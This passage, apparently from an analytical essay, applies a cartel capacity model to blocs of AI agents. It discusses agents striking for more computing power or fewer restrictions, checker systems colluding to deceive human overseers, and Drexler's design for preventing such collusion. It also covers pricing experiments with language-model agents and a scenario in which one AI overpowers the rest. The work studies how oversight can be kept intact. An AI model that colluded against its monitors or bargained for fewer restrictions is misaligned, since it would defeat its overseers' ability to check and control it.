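A group of AI agents could also hold out for better terms from the people who use them. These could include higher pay for their operators, or things the agents themselves might seek, such as more computing power or fewer restrictions. The capacity model applies if an agent that accepts worse terms can worsen them for the others, and if the agents care how much work they get on those terms.

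Suppose humans want 1,000 jobs done, and the three members of a bloc can do 800, 200 and 200. The bloc normally uses only 83% of its capacity, so each member would gain a fifth more work by defecting and accepting slightly worse terms. Humans would still depend on the rest of the bloc for 800 jobs if a small member defected, but for only 200 if the large member did.

A strike is harder to sustain than a high price. The large member earns nothing during a strike, so it could gain 800 in a day by returning to work at nearly the full price, compared with only 133 from breaking an ordinary collusive agreement. Suppose that on the last day of a strike each member expects the full price from tomorrow if everyone stays out, and ordinary competition if anyone returns to work. An 800/200/200 bloc needs a discount factor of 0.92 to keep striking that day, and a 400/400/400 bloc needs 0.75. Both blocs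 would need to be even more patient earlier in the strike.

Unlike buyers in the capacity model, humans can also organise and promise to protect a defector. A member of the bloc sells 83% of its capacity at a price of 1, so it would earn more by selling all of it at any price above 0.83. If humans could guarantee full sales at such a price for as long as the bloc would otherwise have lasted, a defector would earn more every day, and its patience would no longer matter. Once a small member had accepted, the rest would have 1,000 units of capacity for 800 jobs, so a guaranteed price above 0.80 would attract the next one.

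The more idle capacity a bloc has, the cheaper it is to break up in this way. If each of the three members could do all 1,000 jobs, a price just above 0.33 would be enough to persuade the first one to defect. But the guarantee has to hold during a price war, when the other members might offer to work for almost nothing and each human customer would be tempted to abandon the defector. The humans would therefore need to keep their own group together. Banerjee's scheme for protecting price cutters avoids part of this problem by having the market assign them customers.

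Rewards for reporting a bloc don't depend on how much work a member can do. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first agent that reports collusion and smaller benefits to those that report later. In the 800/200/200 bloc, a small member earns a quarter as much as the large one. If a price war would cut every member's profit by the same proportion, a small member also has a quarter as much to lose when the bloc breaks up. A small member could therefore be willing to report the bloc for a reward that would be too small for the large one.

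### Would unequal AI systems stick together?

Writers on AI safety often use "collusion" to mean something broader than high prices. Idowu and colleagues define it as undesired cooperation and, following Hammond and others (2025), treat it as one of the core ways multi-agent systems can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict. A common worry is that AI systems assigned to check one another would instead cooperate to deceive their human overseers.

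Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that designers can prevent collusion among AI systems even if they can't trust any individual system. Some systems would propose answers or plans, and others would check them for errors. Collusion is easier when only a few similar systems are involved, and they communicate freely and can watch one another's decisions over time. Designers can instead use many systems with different knowledge and opposing goals, restrict how they communicate, and give each a single decision to make without any record of earlier ones.

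Drexler mentions differences in capability as an obstacle to collusion, but his argument relies mostly on removing the conditions that make punishment possible, not on weak members being unable to punish strong ones. If a system answers one question and keeps no record of it, the prospect of future cooperation or retaliation can't influence its answer. In the capacity model, this is equivalent to setting the discount factor δ to zero.

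A deception may also be much more fragile than a cartel. If a small operator cuts its price, the others can still sell to everyone it can't serve. But a deception fails if even one critic reveals that an answer is false and the humans believe the critic, however little work that critic does. Drexler therefore recommends designs in which collusion works only if every system takes part.

Keppo and colleagues provide some evidence that adding agents weakens collusion, at least in pricing. Three patient language-model agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five charged only 3% more. But two agents charged 22% more, so adding a third didn't weaken collusion. The agents set prices repeatedly in the same market, so the experiment doesn't test Drexler's single-decision design.

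The main objection is that very capable systems might not need threats. If all of them would gain by cooperating, each might predict that the others would cooperate and do the same. Copies of one model would have especially good reason to expect one another to choose the same way. Designers also can't be sure they have ruled out every way of coordinating, since the systems might find one that no human has considered.

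If this objection is right, making the systems unequal in capacity wouldn't stop them from colluding, because the threshold k̂_n/K̂ applies only to cooperation that relies on punishment. Unequal ability to predict could matter more. A strong system might be able to predict what a weak one would do, while the weak one would have to trust the strong one to cooperate.

But the objection doesn't show that such cooperation would survive Drexler's restrictions. A system can't easily predict another if it lacks information about which systems it is working with, their inputs or their goals, and general intelligence doesn't automatically provide that information. Drexler's case is strongest for large groups of specialised systems and weaker for two systems that debate each other, particularly if they are copies.

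Another reason some people doubt that a bloc of powerful AI systems would last is that its members might cooperate only until one became strong enough to overpower the rest. In the capacity model, this is an extreme case of shifting capacity, because the strongest member's defection would also destroy the others' power to punish it. But members that expected this would have a reason to try to prevent it, for example by limiting how much computing power any one of them could acquire.
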